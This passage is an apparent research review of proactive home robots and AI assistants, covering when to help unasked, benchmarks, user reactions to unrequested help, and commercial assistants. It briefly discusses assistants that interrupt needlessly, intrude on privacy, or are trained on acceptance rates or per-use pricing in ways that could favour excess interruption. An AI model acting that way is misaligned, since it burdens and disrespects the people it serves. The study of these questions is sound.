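A single map won't suit every task, since people accept different distances when a robot is handing them something and when it is passing them. Koay et al. (2017), in *Initial Design, Implementation and Technical Evaluation*, describe a planner that changes the robot's distance and orientation to suit the situation. It runs in a test house with more than 50 sensors that detect what people are doing in places such as the kitchen and dining area. Few homes have that many sensors, and a robot that misjudges the activity will also misjudge the distance.

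### From the laboratory to a home

The general pattern probably carries over to homes better than the exact distances do. The Eindhoven researchers compared their results with two earlier experiments in which people walked past a robot in a corridor. The same curve fit all the results fairly well, across three types of robot, but people in the corridor were somewhat more comfortable at a given distance. Designers can therefore be fairly confident that more space helps and that the benefit levels off, but 70 cm may not feel the same in every home.

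Evidence on older people is thin and contradictory. Torta and colleagues asked older participants to stop a small humanoid robot at a good distance for interaction. Those who were standing stopped it at an average of 1.73 m, according to Oechsner and colleagues. The mostly retired people in the six-week study initially chose distances between 32 and 68 cm. But their robot first drove to 60 cm and they adjusted its position from there, which may have led them to choose distances near 60 cm. None of these numbers is a safe default for someone who is frail, walks with a stick or doesn't hear well.

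The 1.73 m that groups kept from a stationary robot is a poor guide to how close a child alone will come to a moving one. At the festival, when children and adults stepped forward together, one sometimes pushed the other aside to reach the robot. A home robot should be designed for children running towards it, and should slow down or stop when one does, whatever distance it had planned to keep.

Syrdal and colleagues point out that homes are probably more cramped than offices. The six-week study compared a small kitchen with a living room and found mostly small differences in distance, even though people said the rooms felt different. One person in the kitchen disliked having a wall behind them, while another wanted the robot nearer so they could put things on its tray. Together with the 72-person experiment, this suggests that people don't need a much larger gap in a small room. But people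 have less space to step aside there, so a robot that blocks the way can be a nuisance even at an acceptable distance.

Most participants met the robot for an hour or less, with a researcher nearby and nothing urgent to do. A home robot may approach someone dozens of times a day, including when they are tired or carrying a hot pan. None of these studies measured how comfort changes under those conditions. Until someone does, a cautious robot could keep about 1.2 m away where there is room, come closer mainly to hand things over, and let each member of the household change the distance.

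## When should a home robot help without being asked?

A robot can keep a comfortable distance and still be a nuisance if it puts things in the wrong place. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) judge a home robot by comparing how a day goes with and without it. They also tested several decision-making programs on a simulated person who could react to what the robot did. Two programs that had done well on recordings of people's routines did badly in this test, and one made far more work than it saved.

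### Three levels of initiative

Patel and Chernova sort robots by what they know when they choose an action:

- **Reactive.** The robot knows the goal and exactly how the person will pursue it, as on an assembly line where every step is fixed.
- **Collaborative.** The robot knows the goal but not how the person will pursue it. The cook has said that dinner is fish pie, and the robot has to work out whether the potatoes or the fish will come first.
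- **Unprompted.** The robot knows neither. It has only what it can observe now and what it has observed before.

Only a robot that helps without being asked saves people the effort of delegating. But it can also work towards something nobody wants, a mistake the other two can't make.

### A day with the robot and a day without it

Patel and Chernova measure a robot's worth as follows:

worth = change in the value of goals achieved − change in effort

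Both changes are relative to what would have happened if the robot had not been there. Effort includes the robot's own, though researchers often treat that as zero. Suppose someone usually carries a cereal bowl from the cupboard to the table, which takes 1 point of effort, and eats a breakfast worth 10 points. Counting only the effort that goes into the bowl, the robot might do any of these:

| What the robot does | What the person does | Change in goals | Change in effort | Worth |
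|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the bowl on the table | Sits down to eat | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Puts it on the counter | Carries it to the table from there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the wrong cupboard | Searches (2 points), then carries it to the table | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Puts it in the wrong cupboard | Searches, gives up and skips breakfast | −10 | +1 | −11 |
| Puts it on the table on a day when the person eats out | Puts it back | 0 | +1 | −1 |

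A robot that does nothing scores exactly zero, so a household would be better off switching off any robot with a negative score.

Help can also change what people set out to do. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. The robot has then added value as well as saving effort, but it will get in the way if it keeps preparing for scrambled eggs.

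### When the person reacts

To test robots that help without being asked, researchers have usually compared each of the robot's movements offline with a fixed record of what a person did. If the robot puts the bowl in the wrong cupboard, the record continues as if the bowl were still in its usual place. In a closed-loop evaluation, the person reacts to what the robot does, and the robot has to deal with the result.

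Patel and Chernova built such a test in a simulator, with three households whose routines came from crowdsourced descriptions. When the robot moved something unexpectedly, a language model playing the person used the plan for the next two hours to choose whether to leave the object there, put it back, or carry it to where the person would need it. For comparison, a simpler scripted person followed the usual routine and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them.

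The two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, predict which object a person will move next and move it first. Their F1 scores were 0.63 and 0.68 on recorded behaviour, but fell to 0.22 and 0.002 with a person who reacted to the robot.

Some of that drop comes from the test itself. A robot that knew the future scored only 0.62 with the reacting person, which is below what both methods scored offline. It acted one time step ahead, so it couldn't help when the person moved the same object several times within a step. The number of actions saved is easier to interpret:

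| | Net actions saved, reacting person | Actions disrupted, reacting person | Net actions saved, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GAP, the new method | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| Robot that knows the future | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

The percentages are relative to the number of actions the person would have taken alone. "Disrupted" actions are those the person still had to do, but with the object in an unexpected place. For every 100 actions the person would have taken alone, the corrections STREAK caused outnumbered the actions it saved by about 160. It might have done worse if Patel and Chernova hadn't limited it to two movements per time step.

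Patel and Chernova don't combine the two columns because they don't know how much extra effort a disrupted action takes. But the figures show how much extra effort per disrupted action would cancel the savings. For SLaTe-PRO, it is about an eighth of an ordinary action, so SLaTe-PRO probably didn't help. For GAP, it is one and a half ordinary actions, which leaves more room for error.

The scripted person never put anything back just because the robot had moved it, so every method looked useful when tested with that person. The large negative scores therefore depend on how often the simulated person chose to undo the robot's work.

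Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, since each one leaves the home in a state the robot has seen less often. Patel and Chernova prove, for a simple case, that a robot with a 10% error rate that rises by one percentage point with each error will get everything wrong after 90 errors. The proof assumes that the robot never recovers, so it shows what can happen, not what to expect. STREAK and SLaTe-PRO had little protection against this, because they retrained every five days on records that included their own mistakes. Leaving rejected movements out of the training data cut net savings by 14 points with the scripted person.

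### How GAP learns what to leave alone

GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning) spends the first five days only watching. A language model sorts the log of moved objects into activities, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". For each activity, GAP learns which objects the person moves, where, in what order and when. It uses these patterns to infer what the person is doing now and predict what they will do later.

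GAP then considers any helpful movement in which it has at least 10% confidence. This is a low bar, but three further checks can rule a movement out:

- **Order.** GAP holds back if the person still has to do something else with the object first. It shouldn't put the bowl in the sink before breakfast.
- **Timing.** GAP acts only if it expects the person to need the movement soon. "Soon" starts at 30 minutes and changes with experience. It grows by 1.7 minutes after a success and shrinks by 3.3 minutes after the person reverses or overrides a movement.
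- **Acceptance.** For each object and place, GAP estimates how often the person builds on the robot's placement instead of undoing it.

Suppose the robot puts the cook's wooden spoons in a drawer and the cook takes them out again. GAP lowers its acceptance estimate for spoons in that drawer and holds off on repeating the movement that day. The weight of the rejection then falls by a tenth each day, so it counts about half as much after a week. GAP also starts with an optimistic estimate for placements it hasn't tried. The fading and the optimistic start both reduce the problem of one-sided feedback. But GAP can still mistake a lack of correction for acceptance, because a cook who leaves the spoons in the drawer may not have noticed the change yet.

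The timing rule settles where the person reverses about one in three of the robot's movements. If each success saves one action and each reversal adds one, the robot still saves a net one action for every three movements. If a reversal is three times as bad as a success is good, the robot does net harm. Patel and Chernova counted every action equally in their test, so their results can't show which case is more realistic. A household could reasonably want a much lower target reversal rate for anything that belongs to a particular person.

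GAP was more reliable when it helped with an activity the person had already started than when it prepared for a later one. With the reacting person, 62% of its movements were right in the first case and 53% in the second. A cautious owner could therefore switch off preparation for later activities and lose only about a quarter of what the robot does.

The test leaves out much of what makes a robot annoying. The simulated person had instructions to minimise effort, so they never got irritated, told the robot to stop or minded it being in the way. Their goals also stayed nearly fixed, so the test measured only the effort half of the formula. The robot had the location of every object. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, served as both the simulated person and the plain language model that scored −174.5%, so that score is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do. Patel and Chernova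 call for studies with real users to check the simulation.

### Helping around a fixed plan

A stricter approach is to forbid interruptions. In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) don't allow the robot to change the person's plan, ask questions, negotiate or make the person wait. It can only choose a step in the plan and something useful to do during that step, or do nothing.

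Their benchmark, NIABench, describes household scenes in text. In one task, a person finds a tomato, washes it, takes it to the counter, fetches a knife and cuts the tomato. The robot can bring the knife while the person is still at the sink. The researchers' method, NiaRR, first picks the 20 robot actions whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the person's steps. A small trained model then scores every pair of step and action, and the robot carries out the action from the highest-scoring pair.

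| Average over seven test tasks | Steps saved | Tasks completed | Agreement with experts' choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| Best GPT-4 prompting method | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| NiaRR | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |

In the tomato task, NiaRR saved 29 steps when it chose the action and the moment together, but only 19 when it chose the action first and then found a moment for it.

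NiaRR had an advantage, though, because it trained on 2,000 of the benchmark's own episodes, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, had only instructions and at most a few examples. The benchmark is also a weak test of restraint. Only 5% of the training episodes call for no help, so a robot that always helped would be right in the other 95%, and help saved steps in all seven test tasks. The scripted person also carries on whatever the robot does, so the benchmark can't detect when a robot distracts someone by reaching past them.

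Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot, which brought a bin to someone slicing an apple and moved distant objects into a basket while someone else cleared a table. These demonstrations show that a robot can do these tasks alongside a person, but the researchers report no ratings from the people it helped.

### Approaching, holding off and withdrawing

Two studies from late 2026 test whether current models step in at the right times. For *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the robot company AgiBot played recorded scenes to five commercial services that process live sound and video. The scenes are from shops, restaurants and reception desks, not homes. In some, a person could use help or is in danger, as when a child climbs a shelf behind a caregiver's back. In others, people are reading or chatting, and the service should stay silent.

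| | Spoke when help was warranted | Spoke when there was a risk | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Quality of replies after a refusal (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | 29% | 49% | 66% | 2.57 |
| Qwen Omni | 25% | 31% | 50% | 2.56 |
| MOSS Live | 34% | 20% | 42% | 2.53 |
| Gemini Live | 18% | 17% | 24% | 2.63 |
| Doubao | 19% | 24% | 22% | 2.66 |

All five services spoke more often in scenes that called for silence than in scenes where someone could use help. The comparison isn't perfect, because the help scenes were real recordings, while the scenes calling for silence were AI-generated and there were only 50 of them. Still, these results show no evidence that any of the services can reliably tell the two apart.

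The services did better after someone had declined help. The ideal reply was a brief acknowledgement with no further pressure, and when the services spoke, another language model usually rated their replies as close to that. Withdrawing is probably easier because the person has just said what they want. But the refusals were part of the recordings, so the test doesn't show whether a service would repeat the offer ten minutes later.

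Feng and colleagues also added a spoken question at the end of each scene, asking whether the service should step in. The answers scored 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 in scenes that called for silence, but only 0.2 to 1.6 in risky ones. The services may simply tend to say "no" when asked. A service that answers correctly may still speak at the wrong moment when unprompted.

In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use two models. A small model watches continuously and decides whether to respond or stay silent, and a larger one works out what to say or do. They trained the small model on about 20,000 videos, with examples of when to stay silent as well as when to help.

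In video tests where the system, called ProAgent, had only a general role to fulfil, it made 0.18 unneeded responses a minute, compared with 7.65 for the next-best system. That is far fewer, but still about 11 an hour. Its F1 score was only 33%, so it also missed or mistimed much of the help it should have given. Another system made just 0.05 unneeded responses a minute, but mainly because it rarely responded at all, and its F1 score was 1%.

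The researchers then tested ProAgent in 60 situations with a small robot called Reachy Mini, 20 for each kind of help:

| | Guidance: timing error, completion | Warnings: timing error, completion | Social interaction: timing error, completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.3 s, 0.91 | 1.3 s, 0.89 | 2.0 s, 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.5 s, 0.82 | 1.6 s, 0.83 | 9.2 s, 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.6 s, 0.76 | 4.1 s, 0.71 | 11.1 s, 0.68 |
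| Claude Fable 5 | 9.3 s, 0.48 | 21.4 s, 0.33 | 10.1 s, 0.19 |

The large models may have lost partly because they were slow. In the video tests, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models took about 15 to 20 seconds to start a response, compared with about one second for ProAgent. The large models may still be better at judging when to respond. On a separate test with no time pressure, where the models knew what to watch for, they chose the right moment in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with 57% for ProAgent's small model. Two-thirds of the small model's errors on that test were responses that came too early, a weakness language models also showed in group chats.

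None of the three groups of robot situations tests whether the robot can leave people alone. In one of Yang and colleagues' recorded examples, a person slumps onto a sofa, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. That makes sense if the person feels ill, but someone who has just come home from a long day may want the robot to go away.

### A robot that waited for a good moment

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018), an earlier experiment, measured how real people react to a robot's timing. Forty-two people aged 21 to 29 alternated between building wooden structures and taking breaks, while a robot occasionally came in and asked for help with its own task. It interrupted one group after a random wait of 2 to 37 seconds. For the second group, a hidden person watching through the robot's camera chose the moment. For the third, the robot chose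 the moment itself, using where people were looking, their posture and the objects near them.

The robot that chose for itself interrupted less often and at better moments than the random one. It also got more of its own work done, and people rated it as more considerate, but they did not build significantly faster. This fits the laboratory evidence that badly timed interruptions can bother people without slowing them down overall. Measuring only people's output would therefore have missed the benefits of the robot's timing.

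Choosing when to interrupt is harder in a home. The participants were either doing a building task on their tablet or taking a break, so the robot mostly had to tell work from rest. Someone who is cooking moves between concentrating and waiting every few minutes, and may look the same throughout. One of the two hidden helpers was more cautious about interrupting than the other, although they had the same instructions. The robot was asking for a favour, so the results don't show how people would react to a robot offering help.

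The journal version, *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (2018), adds that recognising the objects around a person was a good substitute when the robot had trouble tracking their body. In a kitchen, a hot pan in the cook's hand may therefore be a better reason to wait than the cook's posture.

### When silence is the error

If the cook goes upstairs and leaves a burner on under an empty pan, a robot that says nothing has failed. Patel and Chernova's measure would give the robot a zero rather than count this as a failure, because the outcome is the same as if the robot had not been there. To count it as an error, a designer has to compare what the robot did with the best it could have done. NIABench's ban on interruptions would also be dangerous here, because it would stop the robot from shouting up the stairs.

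Horvitz's threshold can handle this case. If a needless warning loses 1 point and a timely one saves 500, the robot should speak when the chance of danger is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. But when the chance is that low, nearly all of the warnings would be false alarms, and people might start to ignore them. The robot should therefore start with the action that bothers people least, which is to go and look at the pan. If the burner is on and the kitchen is empty, it can call out. If nobody answers, it can turn the burner off and tell the cook, which at worst makes dinner late.

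A possible fall calls for the same approach. Suppose the robot finds someone lying on the floor and puts the chance of a fall at 5%, because this person often does stretches there. A needless emergency call loses 50 points and a needed one gains 200, so the threshold for calling is 50/250, or 20%, and the robot shouldn't call yet. Asking "Are you all right?" loses only 1 point, so it should ask. Say that half of people who have fallen would fail to answer, compared with 2% of people who are stretching. If there is no answer, the chance of a fall rises to

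(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 57%

and the robot should call for help. All of these numbers are invented, but they show why a question that would be a nuisance at most other times is worthwhile here.

Some habits that make a robot considerate are wrong in an emergency. GAP's backoff would make the robot less likely to repeat something the person has just rejected, which is fine for an offer involving wooden spoons but not for a warning about a gas leak. A refusal should end an optional offer. If the danger is still there, though, the robot may have to repeat the warning or tell someone else in the house.

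Current models are not good enough to be the only safeguard. In Feng and colleagues' risky scenes, the service that spoke most often did so only 49% of the time, and it also spoke in 66% of the scenes that called for silence. A household should keep its smoke alarm and could fit an automatic cut-off to the stove, even if it has a capable robot.

### When members of a household disagree

Even a robot that understands a situation may have to choose between people or between things they value. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents 8,707 household scenes with AI-generated images and several reasonable actions for each. In one, a woman is crouching against a hallway wall, crying, and there is water on the floor. The robot could mop up the water before someone slips or try to comfort her.

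The researchers tested ten vision-language models, which take both images and text and are the kind developers use to plan robots' actions. Left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. A robot using such a model might go into a teenager's bedroom to clear a tripping hazard when it should knock or stay out.

When Han and colleagues told models to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual choice, the models picked a suitable action in only 13% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 20% for random choice. They often failed even when they could identify which value each action served. Extra training on similar scenes raised one model's success rate in these cases from 18% to 78%, so the problem looks fixable. The models were small (2 to 8 billion parameters, where their names give a size), and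 larger ones may follow instructions better.

Until they do, a household shouldn't rely on telling the robot to "respect privacy". It would be safer to put firm limits in the software that controls the robot's movements, such as a list of rooms it may not enter without permission.

Patel and Chernova's formula covers only one person, but they discuss what would change with several. The robot would have to learn what each person values and then settle the conflicts. The obvious method, adding up everyone's points, can be unfair because over time whoever feels most strongly would get their way. Suppose clearing the counter is worth 3 points to one partner, who likes it tidy, and −5 to the other, who is cooking and wants everything within reach. The total is −2, so the robot should not clear it. If the tidy partner felt more strongly and the benefit were 6 points, the total would be 1, and the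 robot should clear the counter while the other partner was still using it.

Patel and Chernova suggest that the robot may need some order of control or ownership. For example, whoever is using the counter could decide, and the tidy partner could have it cleared afterwards. This rule is easy to explain and needs no estimate of how strongly anyone feels, but it doesn't settle every case. A daughter may want the robot to watch her elderly father whenever he cooks, while he wants to be left alone in his own kitchen. Patel and Chernova call this kind of choice, between protecting people and respecting their preferences, a genuine ethical problem. A less intrusive device can sometimes avoid it. A sensor that checks only whether a burner has been on too long would address much of the daughter's concern without a robot watching her father.

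## Do people want assistants that hold back?

Many people like to decide when they get help but are slow to ask for it, so an assistant that waits for a request can leave them without help they need. For example, an elderly father who wants to be left alone at the stove might also never call for help.

### The case for initiative

In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) observed 20 people who got stuck while each building a model from 32 pieces. A robot arm fetched some of the pieces on command, but the researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box. Participants who said "need help" could talk to a person in another room, who could not see them.

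On average, people waited 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising that they needed it. Four waited more than three minutes, and two never asked. Two people failed to complete the model, and another two finished it without the missing piece. Afterwards, 13 said they were afraid of bothering the helper, and seven said they feared being judged.

The task was meant to be confusing, and people had to explain their problem to someone who couldn't see it, so they may have delayed longer than they would in a kitchen. But the researchers saw clear signs of frustration or stress, such as face-touching and panting, in 70% of them. A helper who could see these signs could have stepped in.

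Delegating also takes work. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* that someone who uses an ordinary chatbot has to notice that they need help, decide what kind, and put the request into words. Suppose the guests are late, and resetting three timers would take the cook 60 seconds. Explaining the job to the assistant takes 45 seconds and checking the result takes 20, so asking would take 5 seconds longer than doing it by hand, and an assistant that only answers requests would never be given the job. If the assistant resets the timers unasked, the cook only has to check them and saves 40 seconds. If the cook didn't want them reset, undoing it takes 20 seconds. By Horvitz's rule, the assistant should act if the chance that the cook wants the timers reset is above 20/(20 + 40), or a third.

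People sometimes can't ask for help because they don't know there is anything to ask about. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an assistant noticing that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, which the owner had no reason to check. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo argues that most people use only a fraction of the intelligence available to them, and that an assistant should help even when they don't think to ask or don't know how. Simo is an OpenAI executive and was promoting a product, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

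### Asking a person and asking a robot

San Martin and colleagues interviewed 20 participants, of whom 14 preferred to ask a human helper for help and six preferred the helper to step in. When the participants imagined a robot helper, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of the robot stepping in, so at least two liked both.

The paper concludes that people prefer proactive help from robots, but its results show a tie. Support for unrequested help did nearly double. The robot arm in the study only fetched pieces, so no participant received help from a robot.

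The interviews also suggest that a robot helper could make people less reluctant to ask. Seventeen people said they would not have the same difficulty asking a robot, mostly because it wouldn't judge them or have feelings. One said they would ask "much sooner and more often". The study can't show whether people would ask sooner, but if they did, a robot might not need to take the initiative as often as a human helper.

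Even people who liked the idea of a robot stepping in set conditions on how it should help. Nine participants worried about help that came too quickly, and five about help that never stopped. Seven wanted hints instead of complete help, and five of these wanted the robot to point to the missing piece rather than bring it.

### What unrequested help implies

An offer of help can suggest that the person isn't coping. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 92 people imagined writing code with an AI assistant. In one version of the story the person asked the assistant to take over, and in the other it offered to do so without being asked. On a seven-point scale, people who imagined the unrequested offer reported losing more confidence in their own competence (4.21 compared with 3.45) and being less satisfied with the system (3.14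 compared with 4.23).

The difference in satisfaction is solid, but the difference in confidence is statistically significant only after adjustment for age, gender and other traits. CoCreator's offer was also tactless. It began by saying that the person was "taking more time than usual", and proposed to write the code and share it with the team without letting the person review it. A gentler offer might have had a less negative effect.

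Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, used a milder story and a larger sample. They asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either a colleague or ChatGPT. Higher scores in the table mean that people felt more threatened or were more willing to accept the help:

| | Threat, help requested | Threat, help unrequested | Willingness, help requested | Willingness, help unrequested |
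|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 6.24 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 5.43 | 4.91 |

People found unrequested help from ChatGPT no more threatening than unrequested help from a colleague, and only a third of a point more threatening than help they had asked ChatGPT for. Some of the discomfort therefore comes from getting help from an AI at all, and an assistant can't remove that by waiting to be asked.

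In a second experiment with 571 people, threat scores for an assistant built into PowerPoint were 2.47 when it answered a request, 2.93 when it offered to help and waited for permission, and 2.84 when it produced a draft unasked. Asking permission did not make unrequested help less threatening, so designers shouldn't expect a polite "Would you like me to proceed?" to do so. Permission still matters for other reasons. For example, it lets a cook say no and keep the bowl of cooking water.

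Participants in these experiments reacted to a paragraph of text about imagined help, which could bother them but couldn't save them any time. In the toolbar study by Hui and Boutilier, people who had used the help tended to value it more than people who had only imagined it. Studies of imagined help may therefore make initiative look worse than it is.

### Programmers who got real help

Two experiments tested proactive assistants on people writing code. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students, averaging 5.6 years of coding experience, worked with three versions of an assistant called Codellaborator in sessions of about 90 minutes. One version replied only to requests. Another also stepped in without being asked, and a third did so while showing where it was in the code and what it was doing. The students worked more efficiently when the assistant took the initiative,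 but it also disrupted them. Showing its presence reduced the disruption.

*Need Help?* (2024) describes a controlled study of several versions of a proactive chat assistant for programmers. The study measured productivity and how people felt about using the assistant. This study, too, found that unprompted suggestions had benefits, though the benefits depended on the assistant's design.

Unrequested help can speed people up and break their concentration in the same session. Similarly, in laboratory studies of interruption, people sometimes finished sooner but under more stress. The 18 students were 19 to 24 years old, and most were familiar with AI tools. A developer with 20 years' experience and firm habits might gain less and mind the disruption more.

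### Writing the rules in advance

People can keep control of an assistant that takes initiative by deciding beforehand when it may speak. A study by Zhang and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and Cornell University, tried this with 16 employees of a large software company. For a week, the participants did their own writing in an editor with AI "partners" they had set up themselves.

Each partner had a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument. The partner's owner chose one or more events that would make the system check whether a partner should speak: a pause of five seconds, the end of a sentence, or a selected piece of text. The owner also described a condition in ordinary words, such as "when a claim lacks evidence". When one of the events occurred, a language model checked the text and the last 15 seconds of typing against each partner's condition, and chose at most two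 partners.

A chosen partner appeared as a small tag beside the text. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked it, the partner asked a question about the draft, and the writer could discuss the question or have the partner change the text.

Across 66 writing sessions, participants often ignored the tags to keep their flow. They still rated their satisfaction 8.2 out of 10 on average, and ratings rose by about a third of a point with each session. Zhang and colleagues describe setting up the partners as a form of planning, because people had to predict where they would struggle.

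These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the rules caused them. No group used partners with fixed settings or an ordinary chatbot, so people may instead have liked the fading tags or got used to the editor. All the participants already used AI for writing at least once a week.

Rules written in advance also leave the assistant to work out what the writer is doing, which is hard. The same five-second pause can mean that the writer is concentrating, stuck or rereading a sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that unprompted help worked when it fitted the context and respected what the writer was trying to do at that moment, which a rule set beforehand cannot guarantee.

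People may also write bad rules. In the toothbrushing trial, many participants didn't brush at the times they had given, and a cook might also misjudge when a reminder would be welcome. Writing rules takes effort too, although the cook can do it when not busy cooking. An assistant could start from the owner's rules and suggest changes if the owner keeps ignoring the reminders.

### Muse and dots

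In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched consumer assistants that take the initiative. Meta's is called Muse, and OpenAI calls each of its assistants a dot. Both run on their own computers in the cloud and keep working after the customer closes the app.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of unprompted help | Turns a saved recipe video into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party | Spots a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, notices a scheduling conflict |
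| Asks for approval | Before sensitive actions such as sending email or buying something | Before sensitive actions, such as starting a refund request |
| Price | Free for most uses, with paid plans for more | Included in paid ChatGPT plans |

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists further controls. Customers choose which apps Muse can use and whether it may only read their email or also send it. They can see everything it has done and plans to do, and tell it to forget things. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the customer for permission when needed. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), customers can also customise how Muse communicates.

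OpenAI's controls follow a similar pattern. Its launch page, *Introducing dots*, has sections on safeguards, access and permissions, and reviewing and approving actions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can monitor ongoing work and either suggest the next step or complete it.

Most of these controls limit what an assistant may see and do. They protect people from unwanted purchases but do little about unwanted remarks, and Meta's page lists no setting for when or how often Muse may make suggestions. Someone who wants Muse to be both safe and quiet may find that these goals conflict, because Muse has to interrupt more often when more actions need approval.

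Some customers like the initiative. The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* calls a dot's unprompted actions the best thing about having one, and the reviewer's dot had spotted something the reviewer had missed. But this is one journalist's experience of a new product, and a first review can't show whether a dot becomes repetitive, which was Clippy's worst fault.

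### Does a provider gain by interrupting?

A company that charges for each use earns more when its assistant does more, whether or not the customer benefits. An assistant that offers to rearrange the cook's shopping list every evening would bring in money even if the list was fine. A company that charges a flat fee has the opposite incentive, at least once the customer has paid, because it must pay for the computing power that every extra action uses.

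Dots are closer to the flat-fee case. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company first offered dots only on the expensive Pro plan partly because they used so much computing power. In December, after making them more efficient, OpenAI added them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge. Each needless suggestion to a Plus customer therefore costs OpenAI money and brings in no direct payment.

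Flat fees don't entirely remove a company's temptation to have its assistant interrupt people, because the company also wants customers to renew. An assistant that stays silent for a month may look like a waste of money, even if it was right to stay silent. The maker of a free assistant with paid plans, like Muse, has a reason to get people to use it enough to need the paid version. Meta says it doesn't share people's conversations with Muse, or the data on Muse's cloud computer, with its advertising systems, which removes one motive for interrupting but not the others.

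The threat that annoyed customers will leave, which is the usual reply, sets only a loose limit on how often an assistant speaks. Customers do have an alternative, since *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the December expansion as a move against a direct competitor. But suppose the first remark of the day is worth 9 points to the cook, the second 8, and so on, so that the tenth is worth nothing and later ones do harm. Ten remarks are then worth 45 points in total. If a rival assistant offers the same 45 points but the cook would lose 15 by switching, the cook will stay as long as the current assistant is worth at least 30. A company paid by the remark could therefore make 15 a day, five of them harmful, without losing the customer. With no rival, it could make 19, which would bring the total to zero.

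The numbers are invented, but switching is likely to get harder as an assistant learns more about its owner. Muse and dots are both supposed to learn what matters to a person, and a new assistant would have to start again. People rarely notice help they never received, so the risk of losing customers may discourage a company from making an assistant that interrupts too often, but hardly at all from making one that interrupts too little.

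A company can make an assistant that interrupts too much even if it isn't paid for the interruptions. Microsoft sold Office as a package and earned nothing when Clippy appeared, yet it took more than four years to announce that the paperclip would be off by default. Poor judgement and slow correction were enough to cause the problem. Training an assistant on how often people accept its offers could also lead it to interrupt too much, whatever the company charges. Whether assistants interrupt more when companies charge by use is an open question, because the argument so far rests on incentives rather than measurements.

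### Who wants help, and with what

*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, an experiment with 135 people, found that people felt more threatened by unrequested help when the task mattered to their sense of who they were. A keen cook might be glad if a home robot emptied the dishwasher unasked but resent a remark about the seasoning, even a correct one. Someone who cooks only to eat might welcome the remark.

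People's reactions to help also depend on expertise, both their own and the assistant's. One participant in the robot study thought that an expert would want the robot to wait longer before helping. In an experiment with 199 software developers, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) found that unrequested help was threatening only when the agent was more competent than the developer (*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*). In Diebel and colleagues' experiment, the loss of confidence was greater among people who said they knew a lot about AI.

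If Adam and colleagues are right, better models could make the problem worse, because more people will be less competent than their assistant. Another workplace experiment, *The New Social Image* (2026), partly conflicts with this. People felt more capable when the AI took less initiative, but also when it was more competent. Both results could be true, because the two experiments addressed different questions. People may feel capable when they direct a highly skilled assistant but inadequate when it corrects them.

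What people say they want can also differ from what they do. Most participants in the robot study preferred asking a human for help, yet many waited minutes before asking and two never did. A designer would make a helper wait if they used only the interviews, but step in if they used only the videos. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because people can reasonably accept losing a few minutes to work things out themselves, though the loss matters more when the delay is dangerous.

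The writers ignored many of the offers they had arranged to receive but were still satisfied with the system, so an ignored offer does not always mean that the user is unhappy with it. When the offer is a faint tag that disappears by itself, having it available may be worth the small distraction of ignoring it.

This kind of signal might also suit people who dislike asking. San Martin and colleagues suggest that a robot could use a light or a sound to show it has noticed that someone may need help, and then let them carry on. One participant said they would ask sooner if the robot showed it was open to helping, as a person does by making eye contact. The cook would still decide whether to accept help, but could accept with a nod instead of having to ask. The researchers have not yet tested whether such a light gets reluctant people to accept help sooner or just distracts them.

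## How can restraint be built into an agent's objective?

An agent's objective is the score that its training or planning tries to raise. If the score counts only finished tasks, the agent has no reason to avoid disturbing people along the way. A designer can add restraint in four ways, and a real system could use several at once:

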